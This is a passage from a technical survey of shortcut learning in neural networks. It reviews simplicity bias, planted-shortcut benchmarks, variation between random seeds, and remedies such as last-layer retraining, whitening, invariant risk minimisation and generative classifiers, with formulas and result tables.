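Shah and colleagues proved the effect for a network with one hidden ReLU layer. In their data, the first coordinate $x_1$ equals the label $y$. The second, $x_2$, is 0 for one class and $+1$ or $-1$ for the other. The rest are noise. The early push on each weight follows the same formula as for tint, with $x_j$ in place of the tint's strength. For the first coordinate, $y x_1$ is always 1, so the push equals the firing rate, about one half. For the second, the contributions from $+1$ and $-1$ nearly cancel, because with small random weights these values hardly affect whether the neuron fires. So the first weight grows at once, while the second barely changes. By the time the network classifies nearly everything correctly, the first weight is larger than the second by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the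 number of coordinates.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues extended this to a broader family of data whose coordinates are independent given the label. They assume that exactly one coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold. If training converges, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending only on that coordinate.

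The proofs so far assume that one threshold on some feature separates the classes. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, dropped this assumption for networks with small initial weights. Early in training, the neurons that matter cluster around a few directions that depend on the data and not on the number of neurons, so widening the network doesn't add new kinds of feature. For data with an XOR pattern, they also showed that simplicity bias grows stronger late in training, assuming that a network with four neurons converges as their simulations suggest.

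#### A test on real images

The "simple" and "complex" features of ordinary photographs aren't labelled, so Morwani and colleagues used a definition that doesn't need labels. A network has low-dimensional simplicity bias if its predictions depend on only a few directions in its input, and a new model trained on the remaining directions does about as well. To check whether the predictions depended on only a few directions, they combined two inputs, taking those directions from one and the rest from the other.

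| Dataset | Directions kept | Predictions changed by replacing everything else | Predictions changed by replacing those directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 36.0% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 10 | 12.0% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 99.8% |

Any linear classifier with ten classes depends on at most ten directions, whichever features it uses, so dependence on ten directions for Imagenette is not evidence of a shortcut. The second part of the definition matters more, because meeting it shows that the network left useful information unused. Even then, the directions it used may describe the object rather than its background.

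### Simple, easy to learn, or strongly correlated

Correlation, simplicity and ease of learning are different properties, though descriptions of shortcut learning often treat them as one. Correlation is a property of the training data, and simplicity is a property of the rule that turns a feature into a label. How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network and the training method. The table compares three experiments in which networks relied mainly on one feature and neglected another. The percentages show how often each feature alone gives the right label in training.

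| Experiment | Feature relied on | Feature neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, large models | 90%, one threshold | 84%, one threshold |
| Shah and colleagues, noisy simple coordinate | 95%, one threshold | 100%, seven bands |
| Puli and colleagues, linear classifier | 90%, one threshold, values of $\pm 10$ | 100%, one threshold, values of $\pm 1$ |

In the first experiment, the rules were equally simple, so simplicity can't explain which one the networks used, but the stronger correlation can. In the second, the networks relied on the simpler feature despite its weaker correlation. In the third, they relied on a feature that was neither simpler nor more predictive, but was easier to use because of its larger scale. Stronger correlation, simplicity and larger scale can therefore each determine which feature a network uses, but none of them is necessary.

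The joined images don't separate these causes as well as they seem to. The digits are simpler than the vehicles, but networks also classify them more accurately, so the simpler feature was also more reliable in practice. Simplicity is even harder to separate from speed of learning, because a feature that needs only one threshold gives a useful gradient from the first step. Separating the two would require a simple feature that networks learn slowly, such as one with very small values, competing with a complex feature that they learn quickly.

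*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can do worse on one group than another even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group is harder for the network to learn. A high worst-group error therefore does not by itself show that a network used a shortcut.

### A reproducibility study with very few exceptions

Waterbirds and CelebA are large enough for researchers to tune their methods on minority examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a harder situation that is closer to medical research. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 800 images and kept 200 for validation. In the main version of four datasets, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images, which left eight training images and two validation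 images in each minority group. The fifth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope images, and its correlation was not planted. Mature follicles tend to be larger, but the correct criterion is their layers of cells.

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Average over groups | Worst group | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 1.8% | 94.5% |
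| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 7.3% | 79.6% |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender | 72.7% | 38.2% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in tissue | Colour cast of each hospital's images | 55.3% | 9.2% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | Layers of cells | Size | 72.5% | 48.1% | 83.9% |

All figures are test accuracies. The last column gives results for the most consistent of five correction methods. This method alters an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. The teacher in this study was a network trained on balanced data, so the correction used information that was unavailable to the original classifier.

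Ordinary validation gave almost no warning. The Squares network scored 97.5% on its validation images, which had the same correlation as the training set. It had also fitted every minority image in training, as the memorisation account predicts. The CelebA Smiling network, by contrast, classified only 12.5% of its worst group correctly even in training, so a network can fail through a shortcut without memorising the exceptions.

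Delzer and Bender attribute the smaller failure on CelebA Blond to the complexity of gender as a visual feature. That fits simplicity bias, but hair colour is also an easier core feature than cancer in tissue, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Data with a planted shortcut can also contain unplanned ones. In their experiments, some Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in the small sample these all belonged to the same class.

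### When the data can reveal a shortcut

Some spurious correlations cannot be identified as spurious from the training data alone. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner with data from several environments, such as several hospitals. The core features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the shortcut's relation to the label may vary. If the shortcut's relation doesn't vary either, no amount of data can identify the core features in the paper's linear model. For example, if cows stand on grass in the photos from every country, a classifier can't learn from those photos that grass is the wrong cue.

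Variation between environments makes the problem solvable. Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, $k$ the number that carry core features, $E$ the number of environments, and $\gamma$ a measure of how much the shortcut's relation to the label varies between them. The number of examples needed from each environment is then proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

Halving the variation quadruples the number of examples needed. The formula assumes that the environments differ along every shortcut direction, which requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. With 20 dimensions, 4 of them core, the minimum is 17 environments, but the paper's simulations of that size used 4.

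A second theorem concerns computing time. Assuming that a certain search problem has no fast algorithm, Zhou and colleagues construct data in which an exhaustive search can find the core feature but no fast method can. The search is hard because they hide the core feature among many irrelevant coordinates. The shortcut is a single known coordinate whose correlation with the label visibly changes between environments, so a learner could drop it. Finding the core feature can therefore be hard even after the shortcut is removed.

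In experiments on coloured digits, ordinary training reached 69.0% OOD accuracy with 500 examples and 90.0% with 2,000. Training on grey images, which removes the shortcut by hand, reached 82.0% and 93.0%. The loss from colour thus fell from 13 percentage points to 3 with more data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training rose from 68% to 84% in a setting the paper describes as more diverse. But that setting also removed a bias shared by all the environments, which weakened the shortcut overall. Ordinary training gained more than the methods designed to use differences between environments.

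### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from huge datasets that no experimenter controls. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes, collecting 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o itself to suggest a possible shortcut for 1,717 of them, and human reviewers accepted 194. In one kind of case, a model answers that it's raining in a sunny scene because someone is holding an umbrella.

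For each of these questions, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. They then tested 15 models on the 124 shortcuts that remained.

| Questions | Range of accuracy across 15 models |
|---|---|
| Original images with a shortcut | 15.3% to 37.9% |
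| Generated images with the same shortcut | 23.4% to 51.5% |
| Randomly chosen questions | 64.0% to 85.5% |

Every model scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original images for the shortcut questions, but these questions were chosen because a strong model had already failed them. The comparison between generated images with and without the feature is better evidence, though each set has only ten images. A model whose true accuracy was 50% on both sets would show a gap of 30 points by chance in about 13% of cases. With three independent models, at least one would show such a gap in about 35% of cases. Since 64% of the reviewed questions passed, chance can't explain all of them, but some of the 124 may not be real shortcuts.

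Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's score on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on generated images of some shortcuts helped more, raising its score on other shortcuts from 35.2% to 78.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. It may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong throughout the fine-tuning data. Either explanation could account for its 14% loss of performance on ordinary questions. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

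### From planted shortcuts to natural failures

The experimenter chooses how strongly a planted shortcut matches the label and how often it points to the wrong label in the test data, so the size of the failure is weak evidence of how large such failures are elsewhere. Delzer and Bender's planted shortcuts matched the label in 98% of images. In the Follicles dataset, size matched maturity in about 82% of images, and worst-group accuracy was much higher than on most of the planted datasets.

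Researchers who plant a shortcut also choose in advance what causes the errors. After a natural shift, some errors may come from background features or unconstrained directions, so a network that passes every test with planted shortcuts could still fail.

The vision-language study starts from natural mistakes, but it doesn't measure how many of them were caused by shortcuts. Its 124 confirmed cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share could be far higher, because the selection relied on GPT-4o to identify its own shortcuts and discarded every doubtful case. To estimate it, researchers would need to draw a random sample of natural errors, edit the suspected cue out of each image, and count how many answers become correct. They would also need to make edits of similar size elsewhere in the same images, because any edit to an image may change a model's answer.

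## Experiments that change one part of training

Experiments with planted shortcuts change the data, but researchers can also keep the data fixed, change one part of the training procedure, and see whether the errors after a shift change. The smallest such change is a new random seed, which alters the initial weights, the order of the training examples and other random choices.

### Random seeds in image classification

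D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times from the same checkpoint. They tested all the networks on ImageNet images with strong artificial corruptions and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

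| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Networks that did slightly better on ordinary images were not reliably better on corrupted ones. The correlations were weak, and every confidence interval included zero, so researchers could not have used validation on ordinary images to pick out the more robust networks.

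Some variation between runs is just noise from the limited size of the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, estimates how much remains without it. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the fraction of runs that mislabel test image $i$, and errors on different images are independent, then accuracy on $n$ images has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

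Any variance beyond what the formula predicts reflects real differences between the networks. On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points and the formula gives 0.145, which leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2} \approx 0.03$ percentage points.

For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the remaining standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary validation images, 0.071 on a newer test set meant to resemble them, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on sketches. The networks therefore differed very little on the training distribution and considerably more after a shift. Networks that did well after one shift were usually no better after another. The strongest correlation was between sketches and a mixture of artistic renditions, but accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variance in the other. If some seeds made networks more robust in general,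 the correlations would have been stronger.

The medical evidence is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. AUC varied more between seeds on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set ($p = 0.007$). Two of the networks gave similarly calibrated probabilities on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the fifth. They also took ten networks that classify skin conditions and tested, within each of four skin types, whether accuracy varied more between seeds than chance would explain. Only one test gave a low $p$-value (0.03), and four independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about 11% of the time.

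### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found much larger differences on a language task. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. The runs' accuracy on ordinary test pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

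McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to defeat simple rules, such as assuming that a sentence follows from any other that contains all its words. For example, "the pilot called the nurse" doesn't follow from "the nurse called the pilot". The table shows accuracy on three kinds of pair in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Guessing would give 50%.

| Difference between the sentences | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
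|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Noun from a prepositional phrase used as subject or object | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive turned into active without swapping the nouns | 0% | 1% | 4% |

In the first two rows, runs with almost the same ID accuracy behaved very differently on the new pairs, as underspecification predicts. In the third row, every run seems instead to have adopted the same shortcut. However, all runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the shared failure may come from pretraining rather than from MultiNLI. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the pretraining with five seeds and found that results on such tests also depended on the pretraining seed.

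### What variation between seeds leaves open

Variation between seeds is good evidence that the training loss left something undetermined, but it doesn't show which directions are responsible.

The variation may also look small when the unconstrained directions matter a lot. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks by 56 points on average, while their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 2.4. This small spread does not show that seed-dependent weights explain only a small part of the loss. In the earlier linear example, runs with leftover weights of 0.5 and $-0.5$ each mislabel half of a test set made up equally of $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, so they have identical accuracies even though they label every input differently.

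Disagreement on individual images is therefore a better measure than the spread of accuracies. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images and on 24.5% of ImageNet images from the same classes. But disagreement also rises when images are harder, so this measure doesn't isolate unconstrained directions either.

Training runs can differ widely under distribution shift even when they start from the same weights. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times from the same starting weights. The resulting models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The model that did best on the recordings like the training data did worst on the other collection. Most of the measured variation between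 runs remained when they turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The order of the training examples probably caused much of the remaining variation, although they didn't control every source of randomness in the hardware.

The differences between runs don't have to lie along flat directions of the training loss. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of pairs of McCoy and colleagues' networks in varying proportions. The averaged networks had low loss on ordinary data when the two originals handled the special sentence pairs similarly, but often had higher loss than either original when the originals handled those pairs differently. In the second case, the loss surface has a ridge between the two networks. In a linear model with an unconstrained direction, averaging two runs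 doesn't raise the loss because they differ in a weight that doesn't affect it, but BERT runs seem to settle in separate valleys with similar loss.

Smoothness can vary between seeds too. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured mathematically guaranteed robustness to small input changes and found a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds. If some seeds produce smoother networks, differences in smoothness could also explain differences in performance after a shift.

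### Retraining the last layer

When a network mislabels waterbirds on land, its encoder may never have learned the bird's shape, or the encoder may represent the shape but the last layer gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method that helps to tell these cases apart. It freezes the encoder of an ordinarily trained network and trains a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common.

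The earlier two-coordinate model suggests that the effect of retraining the last layer on balanced data depends on what the encoder outputs. If the encoder outputs both coordinates, the ordinarily trained classifier follows the shortcut and mislabels every example whose shortcut is wrong. In balanced data the shortcut is right only half the time, so the best weight for it is zero. Retraining the last layer on this data reduces the error on those examples from 100% to 22.5%, the error rate of the core coordinate. If the encoder outputs only the shortcut, no last layer can beat guessing on the balanced data.

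A large gain from retraining the last layer shows that the core feature was present and underused. A small gain is harder to interpret. The feature may be missing, it may be present in a form that a linear layer can't use, or the balanced dataset may be too small. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the method could improve worst-group accuracy on medical data, but that the retrained classifiers were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

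Experiments on Waterbirds usually start from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds. Even a large gain therefore doesn't show that the encoder learned the core feature from ordinary training on the biased data.

Retraining on balanced groups is also a weak test of feature contamination, because the background features stay within their training range. In the earlier example of contamination, a cool enough tint stopped all the neurons from firing, so no last layer could have recovered the label. A better test would be to retrain only the last layer on labelled images from after the shift. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the encoder still represents the core features in those images, and if it didn't, the problem would probably be in the encoder.

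### Whitening

Balancing the groups requires someone to identify the shortcut and label it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* changes how the last layer is trained without using such labels. Whitening counteracts the max-margin classifier's preference for high-variance directions, which comes from minimising the length of the weight vector. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, the squared length of the original weight vector is

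$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The same reliance on a direction therefore adds one hundredth as much when the direction's variance is 100 as when it is 1. Whitening removes this preference by setting every variance $\lambda_k$ to 1.

The main experiment used a pretrained ResNet-50 encoder fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Whitening its representations before fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, averaged over ten seeds. The last layer was fitted to the same biased examples with and without whitening, so the gain must come from information the encoder already supplied. Whitening also helped on CelebA. Adding it to balanced retraining of the last layer improved results further on Waterbirds but not significantly on the other datasets.

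Whitening can't remove a shortcut that adds information about the label. The paper derives limiting weights for data with a core feature, a shortcut that matches the label in 90% of examples, and more noise dimensions than examples. When the noise on both features has a standard deviation of 0.1, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the shortcut 0.02, however large the shortcut's scale. When the standard deviation is 1, the core feature contributes about 0.40 and the shortcut 0.24.

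On MultiNLI, whitening made the classifier rely on lower-variance directions, as intended, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. This may be because the negation words that act as the shortcut don't correspond to high-variance directions. Those words may also be partly relevant to the task, since negation often changes whether one sentence follows from another.

### Margins in different directions

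If training leaves a network sensitive in directions that carry no information about the label, one might expect its decision boundary to lie close to the data in those directions. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the distance from an input $x$ to the boundary along a direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{|w \cdot u|}.$$

For weights $(1, 0.5)$ and input $(1, 0)$, this margin in input distance is 1 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second.

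Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of Discriminative Features on Deep Network Boundaries*, measured the margin, which is the distance from an image to a network's decision boundary, along different directions. They grouped the directions by spatial frequency, where low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies describe fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and much larger at high ones. When they trained networks on images with the order of frequencies reversed, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. They concluded that the boundary lies close to the data only along directions that help to separate the classes.

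These results count against the simple claim that networks are most sensitive in uninformative directions. But the training images vary in many of those directions, so the loss penalises networks for responding to them. A more relevant test removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, so that the images did not vary there at all, and the margins at those frequencies grew.

A network can have leftover weights and still have large margins along unused directions. In the earlier calculation for a network trained on MNIST, the typical slope along one unused direction was 0.025. Across a group of 64 such directions, the steepest slope would be about $0.025 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.2$, so an image with a score of 2 would have to move about 10 units to reach the boundary. This margin is large compared with those along informative directions, but a natural shift can move an image further.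 Weight decay also shrinks leftover weights, so we can't use large margins in a network trained with weight decay to infer how large the margins would have been without it.

### Invariance across environments

Changing the objective is a more direct way to discourage shortcuts. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments and looks for a predictor that is optimal in all of them. The practical version adds a penalty to the training risk for each environment. This penalty is the squared derivative of that environment's risk with respect to a number $c$ that multiplies the predictor's output, evaluated at $c = 1$. The total penalty is zero if rescaling the output wouldn't reduce the risk in any environment.

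Suppose the labels are $\pm 1$, the loss is squared error, and a shortcut $s$ has correlation 0.9 with the label in one environment and 0.7 in another. Among multiples of $s$, $0.8s$ has the lowest average risk, 0.36. The penalty is the squared derivative of the risk with respect to a factor multiplying the predictor, evaluated at 1. For $0.8s$ in an environment with correlation $\rho$, this derivative is $2 \times 0.8 \times (0.8 - \rho)$, which is $-0.16$ in the first environment and $0.16$ in the second, so the average penalty is 0.0256. A core feature $z$ with correlation 0.55 in both environments gives the predictor $0.55z$, which has a higher risk, about 0.70, but no penalty. Its total loss is lower than that of $0.8s$ only if the penalty's multiplier exceeds about 13. If the shortcut's correlation were 0.8 in both environments, $0.8s$ would also have no penalty, and its total loss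 would be lower at any multiplier.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared this and other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with images from several sources, such as photographs and cartoons. They used the same architecture for every method and put the same effort into tuning each one. No method beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average.

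The comparison shows that many reported improvements came from better tuning or from being measured against a weak version of ordinary training. It doesn't refute the spurious-correlation explanation, because a method designed to remove shortcuts may fail to remove them. The penalty may be hard to minimise, or the available environments may not differ in the shortcut that matters.

### Generative classifiers

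An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns how likely each input is given the label, $P(x \mid y)$, and chooses the label that maximises $P(x \mid y)P(y)$. Because it has to model the whole photograph, training continues to reward learning a cow's shape even if grass is enough to predict the label "cow".

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared this approach with ordinary training and three remedies. They trained every model from scratch and chose settings using only accuracy on ID data. Two of the remedies, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, use one network's mistakes to find examples that contradict a shortcut, then emphasise those examples when training another network. The table shows worst-group or OOD accuracy in per cent. FMoW contains satellite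 images, and CivilComments contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | FMoW | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 50.5 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 53.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9 | 34.0 | 66.3 | 31.0 | 49.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9 | 42.1 | 65.8 | 31.8 | 55.6 |
| Balancing the classes | 31.6 | 68.9 | 78.3 | 26.1 | 58.1 |
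| Generative | 79.4 | 69.4 | 90.8 | 35.8 | 61.4 |

Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training on four of the five datasets, and Just Train Twice did much worse on two. As in DomainBed, remedies looked less impressive when researchers couldn't use the shifted data to tune them.

The generative classifiers did best throughout, but on the image datasets they also had a different architecture and many more parameters. Li and colleagues found that larger ResNets didn't close the gap on Waterbirds, which makes size an unlikely explanation. The generative classifiers were also about 8 and 12 points more accurate on ID data for Waterbirds and FMoW, respectively, so part of their advantage may be unrelated to shortcuts.

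CivilComments allows a cleaner comparison, because Li and colleagues trained the same architecture with different objectives. Training it to predict the label gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Adding the task of predicting the text without the label gave 35.4%, so learning more about the text in general didn't help. Training it to predict the text given the label gave 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. This fall suggests that the model may simply label more comments toxic, which would raise worst-group accuracy if the worst group consists of toxic comments. Comparing the models at equal rates of "toxic" predictions would test this.

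To see why the objective might matter, Li and colleagues also studied a simple generative method called linear discriminant analysis. It models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance matrix. When features are independent given the label, the weight on each is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. Take a core feature with means $\pm 1$ and standard deviation 0.15, and a shortcut of $\pm B$ that matches the label in 90% of examples. With enough data, the two weights are

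$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{2}{0.15^2} \approx 89, \qquad w_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2} \approx \frac{4.4}{B}.$$

The shortcut then contributes about 4.4 to the score, 5% as much as the core feature, and its scale $B$ makes no difference. Whitening removes the advantage of scale in the same way. If the core feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to about 5.6 and the shortcut contributes 80% as much as the core feature. In Li and colleagues' simulations with that noisier core feature, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both before and after the shift. The generative method's advantage therefore depends on a reliable core feature, and a diffusion model of photographs may not behave like this linear method.

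### Large learning rates

Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each step in gradient descent, can change how much a network relies on a shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* tested this on coloured digits, where colour contradicted the digit in 2.5% of training images. The networks trained until they fitted every training example. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, a ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% depending on the learning rate, and larger rates generally did better. For a fully connected network, the range was only 72.7% to 76.1%. For a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

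The proposed mechanism starts from the observation that networks usually learn the shortcut first. Large steps then make the scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. Suppose every ordinary example has a score margin of $k$ and every exception a margin of $-k$. With the logistic loss, the ratio of an exception's loss to an ordinary example's loss is

$$\frac{\ln(1+e^{k})}{\ln(1+e^{-k})}.$$

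This is about 4 for $k = 1$ and about 750 for $k = 5$. If 2.5% of examples are exceptions, their share of the total loss rises from 10% to 95%. Large learning rates would then act much like giving the exceptions more weight.

Networks were more accurate on the unbiased test images if exceptions had at some point made up a larger share of their loss. This fits the mechanism, but the learning rate could also change something else that causes both the larger share and the higher accuracy. The paper also compared its account with that of Puli and colleagues, who had suggested that large learning rates help by making margins more equal. On two datasets of digits, the average losses on ordinary examples and exceptions were closer together in networks trained with small learning rates, which is the opposite of what that suggestion predicts.

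### Why a working remedy doesn't identify the cause

A researcher first has to establish that a remedy works. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. Ginjala and colleagues use a threshold of 2.77 standard deviations to compare two single runs. For the ResNet-50 networks on pixelated images, the standard deviation is 2.4 points, so one run of a new method would have to beat one run of the old method by more than 6.6 points.

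Even a large, repeatable gain may have several possible explanations. The learning-rate study varied other settings one at a time for a ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits. The following results are for the unbiased test images.

| Setting varied | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3% | 92.2% |
| Batch size | 68.4% | 90.3% |
| Momentum | 68.4% | 91.2% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 72.9% | 90.3% |
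| Penalty on squared weights | 71.7% | 89.7% |
| Loss that emphasises hard examples | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 68.7% | 91.0% |

The experimenters had planted a shortcut and knew that it caused much of the failure. In a natural dataset, nobody would have known this, and researchers could have mistaken any of these gains for confirmation of the explanation that inspired the remedy. They could have taken the last row as evidence that sharp minima caused the errors, and the rows on weight penalties as evidence of excess capacity or a lack of smoothness.

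These experiments are ambiguous partly because most changes to training do several things at once. A penalty on squared weights, for example, shrinks leftover weights, smooths the function and limits the effective capacity. A remedy can also compensate for a cause without removing it. For example, retraining the last layer on balanced data can correct a classifier even though its encoder still represents the shortcut as strongly as before.

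More informative experiments keep the remedy but block the mechanism by which it supposedly works. To test the account of large learning rates, one could keep the rate high but rescale the losses in every batch so that the exceptions' share of the loss never exceeds their share of the examples. The account would gain support if the benefit disappeared; otherwise, large steps must help in some other way. For whitening, one could plant a shortcut with low variance in the representation. Whitening should then give no benefit, and might do harm by making that shortcut easier to use.

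## Comparisons across many trained models

Changing one part of training shows what that part does in one kind of network. To see whether a pattern holds more widely, researchers collect many models, measure a property of each on in-distribution data, and check whether it predicts accuracy after a shift. A property that predicts well helps people choose a model before they have shifted data, but it may explain little about why errors occur.

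### Accuracy on the line

The simplest property to try is ID accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern image networks. Both axes were scaled by $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change. On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line. The last column gives the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains.

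| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set made to resemble CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newer test set made to resemble ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
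| iWildCam, from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2 and several other test sets, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training examples changed its accuracy before and after the shift, but the two accuracies kept the same linear relationship. In those comparisons, a larger network did better after the shift only to the extent that it did better before it.

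For some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy showed no linear relationship. On Camelyon17, which tests models on tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies between about 50% and 95%. Much of this variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, so random seeds don't explain all of it.

A simple model shows when to expect a line. Suppose that inputs with label $y = \pm 1$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the mean to $y(\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ of length 1,

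$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) = \frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{\beta\, w\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $w$, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies on a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, ID accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% correspond to OOD accuracies of about 72%, 87% and 95%.

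The last term becomes large if the shift works against the trained weights, as when a shortcut reverses. A tight line therefore suggests that the shift did not specifically affect the features that distinguish better models from worse ones.

The model also assumes that the noise has the same shape before and after the shift. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, but only 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction.

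### Robustness beyond the line

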